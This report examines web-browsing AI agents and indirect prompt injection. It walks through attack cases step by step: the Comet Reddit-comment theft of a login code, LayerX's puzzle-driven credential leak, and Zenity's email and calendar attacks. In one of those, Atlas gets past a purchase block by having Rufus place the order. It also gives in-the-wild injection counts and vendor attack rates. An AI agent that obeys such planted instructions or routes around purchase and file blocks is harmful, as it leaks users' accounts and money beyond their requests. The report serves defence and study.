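# Delegating sensitive tasks to AI agents that can be misled by web pages, and what people should still approve

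## How a web agent reads a page and acts for its user

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms for a user. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and that developers have trained to follow instructions. Unlike a chatbot with web search, which mostly finds and summarises pages, a web agent also changes things on the sites it visits. It often works inside accounts where the user has already logged in, so it can send a message or pay for an order. Some agents open their own browser, while others run as extensions inside the user's existing browsing session (*GapLeak*, 2026).

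Strangers write most of the pages a web agent reads, and text on a page can divert the agent from the task its user gave it. Users therefore have to choose which tasks to hand over, and which actions within those tasks a person should still decide. Both choices depend on how a page becomes input for the model and on whose authority the agent uses when it clicks.

### From the request to the click

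Agents have to work across websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a post from Google's browser security team, gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks an agent to do this with a recipe blog and a grocer's site where the user is logged in.

The code around the model, called the harness, first converts the recipe page into text or a screenshot that the model can process. The text comes either from the browser's internal tree of page elements (the DOM) or from the accessibility tree, a simpler list of labels and buttons that screen readers also use. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) specifies what one text-based agent receives at each step: the user's instruction, the last action with any error message, the current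 web address, and a flattened accessibility tree in which every clickable element has a short identifier. If all of this would exceed 26,000 tokens, the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary.

The conversion affects what reaches the model. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button further down the page, while a text-based agent may receive that button straight away. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI agents and found that ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome picked up page elements that never appear on the screen. The model may therefore read text that a person watching the same page cannot see.

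The model responds with an action. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that in a text-based set-up the model names an identifier and the harness clicks the matching element, while with a screenshot the model gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the developer's application then carries out the click, returns the result (typically a fresh screenshot) and calls the model again. The cycle repeats without input from the user until the model stops requesting actions. One reply can contain several actions in a row, such as a click, some typing and another screenshot.

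When the shopping agent clicks "Add to cart", the browser sends the grocer's server a request with the user's cookie attached. A cookie is a small piece of data that the browser keeps and sends back with later requests. This one contains a session identifier that the server stored there when the user logged in. IETF's *Cookies* (2026), the current draft of the internet standard, explains that the server uses this identifier to look up the session it belongs to. This browser state, the signed-in session, makes the grocer treat the agent's request as the user's own. All seven browsers in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test gave their agents the user's personalised view of a page, although Atlas's Agent Mode first had to be switched to its logged-in setting.

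### Instructions and page text in one sequence

*Probe to Act* (2026) gives a formula for one step of the loop. In simplified notation it reads:

$$(a, r) \sim M(S, U, H, P)$$

Here $a$ is the next action and $r$ is a short written rationale for it. The model $M$ draws both from a probability distribution that depends on four inputs: the developer's standing instructions $S$ (the system prompt), the user's request $U$, the history $H$ of earlier steps, and the page $P$ as the agent currently observes it. Because all four can change the probability of the next action, nothing in the expression limits the page, which a stranger wrote, to supplying facts rather than instructions. Most such agents keep their past actions and rationales in $H$ but discard the old pages, so a page that influenced a rationale can still affect later actions after its own text is gone.

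Developers use tags to label the parts of a model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes that input as a single stream of tokens, which the tags divide into roles such as system, user and tool. Web pages arrive under the tool role, which is supposed to mean that the model should use their content but never obey it. But the tags are tokens in the same stream, so the model has to learn from training examples that the user's instructions take priority over the page's. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that this learned priority can fail under attacks that the training did not cover.

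Attackers try to exploit that through indirect prompt injection, in which they place instructions in content an agent reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the agent, only with content the agent will later process.

Ye and colleagues found mixed evidence on how well models have learned the ranking. When a web page contained a plain fake command from the user, most of the models they tested ignored it at least 98 percent of the time, though one small open model obeyed in 26 percent of cases. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. When text under a tool tag was written in the style of a user's message, the classifiers for three models put the probability that it was user text between 79 and 88 percent. Across 1,000 attempts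 to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The team suspects that models resist plain attacks largely because they have memorised patterns, which would not help much against a new attack.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the contents of the field as a command. An LLM can't offer the same guarantee, because it treats instructions and data alike, as text from which to predict the next token. Training and labels can make the model more likely to keep the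 two separate, but nothing enforces the separation, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

### Two sites, one agent

Ordinary browsers also handle pages written by strangers. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) assumes that some authors of web content may be malicious. Browsers therefore group content by origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. Under the same-origin policy, content can interact freely with other content from its own origin but generally cannot read information from another. A recipe blog in one tab cannot read the grocer's page in the next tab, whatever the blog's author writes. If information has to move between sites, the user moves it, for example by copying a bank account number from one page and pasting it into another, as the University of Washington explains in its news item on the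 browser study.

To complete the shopping errand, the agent has to read the blog and act on the grocer's site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats every website as a separate trust zone and the agent's conversation history as another. When the agent reads the blog, the text enters that history, which the agent then uses to choose its next action on the grocer's site.

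Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that for agents with this kind of access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injected instructions. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from one origin embedded in a page from another. The researchers demonstrated a theft with Atlas, which passed content from one origin to another. With the other three, they found the preconditions for such a theft but no working injection, though they did not search hard for one. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, so the two sides disagree about how much the Atlas result proves. The tests date from January and February 2026, and these products change quickly.

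Firefox's AI Mode avoided most of the risk in those tests because it gave the model only the outer page's text, did so only after the user pressed a button, and could not act on websites. It therefore could not have bought the flour either. Parker describes a middle course for Chrome, in which a component that never sees page content decides which origins are relevant to the task, and the agent may read from and act on only those. For the errand, that would presumably include the blog and the grocer but not the user's bank, though a comment under the recipe could still affect what the agent does at the grocer.

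The same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages, but it doesn't restrain an agent that has the user's access to both. *Agentic Browser Security*, by the browser company Brave, demonstrates Comet giving away a one-time password because of a comment on a web page. It calls protections like the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a page's instructions, which is a little too strong because the policy still blocks those scripts.

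### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files anywhere in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. People who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. That person did not have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

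A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target that another party chose. In Hardy's example, the compiler held authority from both the company and whoever ran it, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. Refusing every file name in SYSX would block people with legitimate files there, and refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only a permission that the user had supplied.

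Browsers could be confused deputies, programs tricked into misusing their authority, before web agents existed. An IETF draft standard explains that a page can make a browser send a request to another site, and the browser may attach that site's cookies. The attacker chooses the action, and the user's session authorises it. Websites have defences, such as cookies that the browser withholds when a request starts on a different site. These defences are unlikely to stop a misled agent, because it acts on the site itself, for example by opening a grocer's page and pressing a button there.

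In the errand, the agent corresponds to the compiler and the signed-in session to the compiler's permission to write, and a comment under the recipe can name the target. The agent is more exposed than the compiler because text on a page can change what kind of action it takes, whereas Tymshare's user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to. David C argues that engineers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, but that LLMs are "inherently confusable" and the risk will not go away, so designers should use controls outside the model to limit an agent's actions. On this view, the potential damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

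### What it means to trust a page

An agent trusts a page when it acts on the page's content without checking it independently. "Trust" here refers only to the agent's behavior. An agent can trust only part of a page. On a recipe page, for example, it may ignore a suspicious comment and, in the same step, accept the amount of flour in the recipe. Some trust is unavoidable, because the user sent the agent to the page to use what it found there. To check the content independently, the agent would have to compare it with a second source or the user's original request, or ask the user.

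Developers train many current agents to be suspicious of instructions on web pages. In one of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the user's prompt told the agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini would not. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections and also runs classifiers on the screenshots Claude receives. When the classifiers flag a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands in web content that conflict with the user's instructions, and that working in logged-in applications raises the risk of a bad outcome.

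A page can mislead an agent with false information as well as with injected commands. If a recipe lists 500 grams of salt, by mistake or out of malice, the agent may well buy that much. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give a more serious example, a phishing page with a fake telephone number for the user's bank. The agent may recognise the page as fake at the time, but if the number remains in its chat history, it may supply that number weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) class malicious data separately from indirect prompt injection and mention attacker-supplied values in financial operations as an example.

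Manipulative design works through layout and defaults. The grocer's checkout might pre-select a paid membership and make the option to decline hard to find, even if every word on the page is true. Someone could also inject an instruction, such as a comment under the recipe telling the agent to change the delivery address. Parker points out that such instructions can appear in user reviews and third-party frames, so users cannot avoid them by visiting only reputable sites.

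These differences matter for defence because a future model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore the comment about the delivery address but still buy the salt.

### What to hand over, and when a person steps in

A sensitive task is one that can expose private data, spend money, speak for the user or change who has access to an account. Paying for the groceries is sensitive, but summarising the recipe in a signed-out browser is not. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In their FAQ, updated in April 2026, they advise only caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside pages. Both recommendations concern products, but the choice of task probably matters at least as much, because an agent cannot misuse an account it cannot reach. Some proposed rules go further and restrict which powers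 an agent may hold at the same time.

After a user hands over a task, the agent can still pause to ask for approval before it takes a specific action, a step called confirmation. Parker says Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, and that it tries to ask before purchases and messages. Anthropic warns developers that a single reply from the model can complete a multistep action, so the check has to come before each action, not once per reply. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research on security warnings, which found that people do not reliably notice them and that frequent permission requests wear people down.

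Supervision means a person watches the agent work and can stop or correct it at any time. Chrome supports this with a running log of the agent's steps and a button to take over. A supervisor might catch the salt, which no list of dangerous actions would include. But watching uses up the attention the user hoped to save by delegating, and a supervisor can't see hidden text on a page.

After-the-fact review means checking a record of what the agent did once it has finished. David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, partly because attackers tend to need several tries and their failed attempts leave traces. Review may be enough oversight for a shopping cart, since the user can remove an unwanted item before paying, but it cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password.

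## From the Comet demonstration to attacks found on live websites

### A summary that gave away an account

In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found that an attacker could take over a Comet user's account by leaving a comment on Reddit. Comet is the AI browser of the search company Perplexity. Brave published the finding on 20 August 2025 in a post by Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, the company's vice president for privacy and security. Brave was building a competing browsing assistant, Leo, and had examined Comet for comparison.

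In the demonstration, a user opens a Reddit thread in which one comment has instructions behind a spoiler tag, the cover that people normally use to hide plot details. The user clicks Comet's button for summarising the page and does nothing more. Comet then takes four steps:

1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address.
2. It starts a login with that address, so that Perplexity emails the user a one-time password, a code that works for a single login.
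3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code on Reddit, as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker reads the reply and can now log in to Perplexity as the user.

Comet was vulnerable because it passed part of the page to its model without labelling which text came from the user and which from the page.

Chaikin reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later, but a retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later patch had worked, so Brave published the flaw a week after the test. It then updated the post because further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave's October follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), disclosed another way to attack Comet, through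 screenshots, and a flaw in Fellou, a smaller AI browser.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). It said it would rely on automated attacks against its own products and on fast responses to new attacks.

### Why a request to read was enough

Summarising a Reddit thread requires only the text of one page, but Comet handled the request with the same powers it would have used to book a flight. It could open other sites, read inside signed-in accounts, and type and submit text. Comet did not limit these powers to what the user had asked for, so once the comment had replaced the task, it could use all of them to follow the comment's instructions. In the read-only AI Mode that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in Firefox, the same comment could have done little more than spoil the summary.

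The attacker in the demonstration completed the attack through the user's mailbox, without ever learning a password. Many services send login codes and password resets by email, so an agent with access to the mailbox can get into accounts the user never mentioned.

Brave recommended that browsers separate user instructions from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, and involve the user in sensitive actions, for instance by prompting them just before sending an email. It also recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing so that users couldn't start it by accident. Comet carried out all four steps without asking for approval. If it had asked before the last step, a user who wanted a summary would have seen a request to post their email address and a login code on Reddit, and most people would presumably have refused.

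That defence works only if the agent leaks the secret through an action that looks like sending. The security company Zenity later demonstrated an attack on Comet in which the agent leaked the contents of local files by loading a web page. A rule requiring approval for posts and emails would have stopped Chaikin's attack but not Zenity's.

### Six browsers and a puzzle

LayerX, a browser security company, ran a test that it named BioShocking after the video game *BioShock*. The user visits a malicious page and asks the agent to solve the puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple sums, so the agent learns that supposedly incorrect actions lead to success. The final step requires the agent to go to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, copy login credentials from it and hand them over. LayerX used a harmless file in a controlled environment.

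All six products that LayerX tried completed the final step: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The results reached the press on 24 June, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, five to eight months after the vendors were notified. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its product, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered.

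All six agents failed, but LayerX gives only one result per product and doesn't report the number of attempts. The results therefore show that each agent could fail in this way, but not how often. The attack also requires more from the victim than Chaikin's did, because the user has to open the attacker's page and tell the agent to play.

LayerX says the agents came to treat their situation as fiction and stopped applying real-world safety rules. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. The user had told the agent to win a game and the page set the rules, so most of the task was following the page's instructions. An agent can't do such a task if it ignores those instructions, so it has to recognize when they stop serving the user, and none of the six agents did.

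LayerX wants agents to ask before they *read* anything in a signed-in account, a step earlier than the email prompt Brave proposed. A request to read from GitHub would have looked odd to a user whose agent was supposed to be doing arithmetic. But under the same rule, an agent helping with an inbox would have to keep interrupting the user to ask for reads that the task plainly needs.

### PleaseFix

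Zenity gave the most extensive demonstrations, at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2026. Michael Bargury, a co-founder, and the researcher Stav Cohen showed attacks on five products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes the results. Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding the same week, so it had a strong incentive to make the problem look large.

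Zenity's claims have some outside support, however. It reports working attacks on Claude, Comet and Gemini. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who have no such product to sell, had found only the preconditions for an attack in the same three products. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that such attacks are to some extent the ones someone would use on a person, adapted for machines, and that agents still fall for some that would not fool people.

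Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome began with one malicious email and a user who asked for a summary of their inbox. Zenity then copied the victim's mail, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker can trigger a login or password reset and have the agent watch Gmail for the code. Chaikin's attack worked the same way a year earlier.

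On Comet, the user only had to ask the agent to accept a calendar invitation. The invitation led the agent to read local files. If the 1Password extension was unlocked, the agent also gave the attacker the user's entire password vault and locked the user out of it. Other attacks reached services running on the victim's computer, which let Zenity take control of the machine with Comet and with Gemini, and corrupt a database with Edge.

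Some of the damage lasted beyond the session. In one attack, Zenity planted false entries in the browser's history, which agents later read as facts about the user. Atlas then added the attacker to a private GitHub repository. If the user had noticed something wrong and closed the browser, the attacker would still have had standing access, which is permission that remains after the agent's task ends.

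Zenity says that the attack on Claude worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Such a mode protects users only at the steps where the agent asks, and only if the question makes the consequence clear.

The other attack used OpenAI's Atlas on Amazon. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button. The attack had Atlas fill the victim's cart and change the delivery address to the attacker's. Because Atlas couldn't check out, it then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which was charged to the victim's card. To protect the user, OpenAI would have had to stop Atlas from spending money by any route, or from changing the delivery address.

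Vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Anthropic received reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label companies generally use for reports they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged its report in January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that both sets of problems were still unpatched when Zenity published. It said Atlas had no easy patch because the attack relies on what the product is designed to do, which is to read pages and act across the user's accounts.

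Perplexity did block Comet's access to local files. Zenity got around the block twice.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already closing Atlas by July 2026 and moving its agent features to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension. Zenity's results for Atlas may or may not apply to the app or the extension.

### Counting injections on the live web

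In all these cases the attackers were researchers and the victims were test accounts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections that strangers had put on the web, searching 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The data came from about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

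The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injection attempts, drawing on earlier research and generating variants, then searched Common Crawl for exact matches and found 27,860. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers went through the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and kept those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

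Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The team ran targeted searches on both, so these results help show what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The team then sorted all 15,387 by apparent aim. One injection can count under several.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
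|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections target the crawlers that collect web text for AI companies, and many were written by website owners to keep those crawlers away. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted the system prompt, which matters more to the developer than to the user. Only four resemble the theft in the Comet demonstration.

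Chaikin's scenario, in which a stranger leaves a comment on a site the user trusts, was also unusual. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed about 81 percent of the injections. Another 18 percent were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 220 injections, under 2 percent, came from users' comments and posts.

A browser agent would probably never receive many of the other injections. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Crawlers may store these headers, but the software that runs a web agent typically leaves them out. Hidden text in the page itself can still reach some agents. Khodayari and colleagues found that people could not see about 87 percent of the injections, including those in headers, so a person supervising an agent would seldom have noticed one.

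The team also tested 100 of the injections they had collected on 13 models, presenting the pages in four formats and asking for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received plain text followed it most often, at 8 percent. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, with no tools or accounts involved, whereas the published attack rates for a product such as Claude in Chrome come from much more determined attackers.

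Google's security researchers reached a similar view of who is responsible. They searched crawled web pages, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the number at two to three billion pages a month. Their April 2026 report, as quoted in Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), attributes most of the prompt injections they found to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought these attempts, as written, were unlikely to succeed.

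Malicious injections may be becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues write that Google reported a 32 percent rise between November 2025 and February 2026, though their own data ends before that period.

### Pages that try to take money

The aims in the table do not include payments, but other researchers have found pages designed to make agents spend money. On 3 March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in its report *Fooling AI Agents*. One page is designed to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Others are designed to make agents buy a pair of running shoes, make a donation or pay for a subscription.

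Attempted transactions made up 6.2 percent of the injections in Unit 42's data. Irrelevant output was the most common aim, at 28.6 percent, followed by destruction of data, at 14.2 percent. Unit 42 publishes these shares without the total number of injections, so readers can't work out how many pages were meant to get money. Its severity ratings are based on what the attacker wanted, so the $5,000 page counts as "high" whether or not any agent would pay.

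Unit 42's most elaborate example was an advertisement for supposed military glasses. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to get a scam past the AI systems that vet advertisements rather than to mislead a user's agent. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed system. It still describes injection as "actively weaponized", which is a fair description of what people are putting on pages but goes further than its evidence about whether the attacks work.

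Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents two campaigns that look more like organised crime. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, describes the first, a payment scam that targeted AI coding assistants with a website imitating the documentation for a fake Python library. SC Media adds that Zscaler traced the operator to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites, which asked agents for small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

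These requests would be harder for a person to catch than the one in the Comet demonstration. A user who wanted a summary has no reason to approve a public post containing a login code. A programmer who has asked an agent to install a library may well approve a small fee requested by what looks like the library's own site. Approval works best when the attacker's action is unrelated to the task, but the attackers in this campaign made the payment look like part of it.

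The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to persuade AI models that the imitation was genuine. SC Media describes the attempt as unsuccessful. Had it worked, the agent would have recommended the false site and the user would have taken any sensitive action there, so the agent would have had nothing to submit for approval.

The operators of both campaigns first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Avoiding doubtful websites gives users little protection once an agent does the searching.

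### Attacks by email

Instructions planted on a web page reach an agent only if it visits that page, but an attacker can send a message to any email address they know. Two of Zenity's attacks were sent this way, one in an email and one in a calendar invitation.

Until recently, criminals who put prompt injections in emails were mostly trying to get past AI security tools and deceive the person who opened the message. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that almost all the prompt injections their company had been seeing in real attacks tried to make these tools classify a malicious message as safe.

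Sublime Security, which sells email protection, published a report on 26 October 2026 titled *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. Invoice fraud is an old crime in which someone sends a business a false bill and hopes an employee will pay it. This campaign also tries to influence the software that now handles some of that mail. If an agent can read bills and pay them without an employee's approval, the criminal no longer has to fool a person.

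The campaign, Zscaler's scam sites and Unit 42's twelve cases are evidence of attempts. Evidence of a loss would have to show that an agent paid, leaked or deleted something because of what it read. In May, Darktrace, another security vendor, wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims so far. Security vendors have little reason to understate that number.

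The count is probably still too low. Someone who loses a few dollars to a false fee may never connect the charge with a page that their agent read, especially if the instruction was invisible. Attacks on AI systems inside companies may never become public.

### How often a user might meet a hostile page

An agent that opened 100 pages a day, picked at random from the October 2025 crawl, would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. The injection would most likely be a request for junk output or a ban on copying.

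People don't browse at random, though, and the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts. Most users would therefore never see one, while regular visitors to an affected site might see one every day. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites ranked below the top 100,000. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites, which matters because people want agents to shop for them. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

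The crawl also has poor coverage of the places where web agents are most exposed. It contains little from behind a login, so it misses most social media feeds and all private mailboxes. Google's search also left out social media, and would probably not have found a comment like the one in Chaikin's demonstration. A site can hide an injection from the crawler by showing it only to AI agents. The team also searched text for known phrases, so they could have missed injections in images, in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. They call their count a lower bound for these reasons.

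This last limit matters when comparing the count with the demonstrations. A search for stock phrases finds crude attacks, the kind current models mostly resist, but could easily miss a careful one such as Zenity's calendar invitation, which Zenity describes as indistinguishable from a real meeting request.

For most people, then, an ordinary web page was probably very unlikely to try to rob them through their agent in late 2025. Nobody has published a comparable figure for email, and an average would be little use to someone an attacker has singled out. A company that lets an agent pay its bills has to expect fraudulent invoices, however rare injections are on the web, because fraudsters choose their targets.

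## Claude in Chrome: what published attack rates tell a user

A hostile page does harm only if the agent follows its instructions. Developers measure how often this happens with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Anthropic has published these rates for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, since the first preview in August 2025, and few of its competitors publish anything similar. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Google's included no prompt-injection benchmark and that only Anthropic's showed how the rate rises when an attacker can keep trying.

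The latest rates are close to zero, but they depend on which attacks Anthropic tried and which safeguards were on. Users can switch some of those safeguards off in their settings.

### From one attack in four to almost none

For the preview, Anthropic ran 123 test cases against the extension in "autonomous mode", in which Claude acted without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them, according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). The higher figure matches 29 successes in 123 cases, but no whole number of successes gives 11.2 percent (13 would give 10.6 percent and 14 would give 11.4). Anthropic presumably repeated some cases or changed the set, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and noted that Anthropic did not recommend the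 autonomous mode.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker adapted as it went and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards and 1.4 percent of the time with newly improved safeguards.

By mid-2026 the test from the preview had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the test's attacks worked on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with the extra safeguards off. Anthropic has since replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who try to break a system so that its owner can fix it.

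The newer tests involve two safeguards. Probes scan each page or email that Claude opens and warn Claude if the content looks like an injection. A classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks the action if the two don't match.

| Test | Model | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Preview version | None | 23.6% |
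| | | Those of August 2025 | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | None | 8.0% |
| | | Older set | 7.6% |
| | | Improved set | 1.4% |
| 2026: red-teamers' attacks, number of scenarios and attempts not published | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| | | Probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| | | Probes and classifier | 0% |
| | Fable 5 | Probes and classifier | 0.3% |

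The 2026 rates count only attacks that reached the model, so Anthropic left out any attack where Claude never opened the page containing the injection. All the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in scenarios that Anthropic classifies as low severity.

Opus 4.5 was run on both of the later tests. With the best safeguards of November 2025, its rate was 1.4 percent on the old test and 16.7 percent on the new one. Anthropic had also changed the grading and turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, so better attacks may not account for the whole difference. Still, anyone who took 1.4 percent as a fixed property of the product in 2025 would have badly overestimated its resistance to better attackers.

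The safeguards did even worse than the model on the new test. On the old test they cut Opus 4.5's rate by more than four fifths, but on the new one they hardly lowered the rate from 17.6 percent. The same reduction would have brought it down to about 3 percent. Attacks good enough to fool the model seem to have mostly got past the probes as well.

Anthropic has since trained its probes on more types of attack and added the classifier, so the current rates may last longer. It also adds each new successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. It does not say whether it kept the red-teamers' test attacks out of that library. If the library included them, the 0 percent rate partly measures how well Claude handles attacks already used in training.

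Other published figures are just as hard to compare. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31 percent for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, tested in 129 browser environments. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08 percent for the same model with safeguards, based on internal testing that combines known techniques. The safeguards must account for some of the difference, but one rate may be per attempt and the other per environment, and rates per attempt are usually far lower.

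The system card for Opus 5 (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model) then reported a 0 percent attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those scenarios surely aren't a random sample of real attacks, but even if they were, 129 failed attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

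There is still evidence of improvement. With safeguards off for both models, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.5 against the red-teamers' attacks. On a general injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the product page's figures for Fable 5 no longer describe the company's newest model.

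### What the permission settings change

Users choose how much Claude asks from a drop-down menu in the side panel. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes.

In "Manually approve", Claude first proposes a plan that names the websites it wants to use and what it intends to do there. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out on its own, and asks again before it departs from the plan or takes certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. Claude therefore doesn't pause before each action, although the guide's short description says it does. If an injected instruction involves only the approved sites, Claude might not ask the user before following it.

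In "Automatically approve", the default in the side panel, the classifier handles most approvals. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

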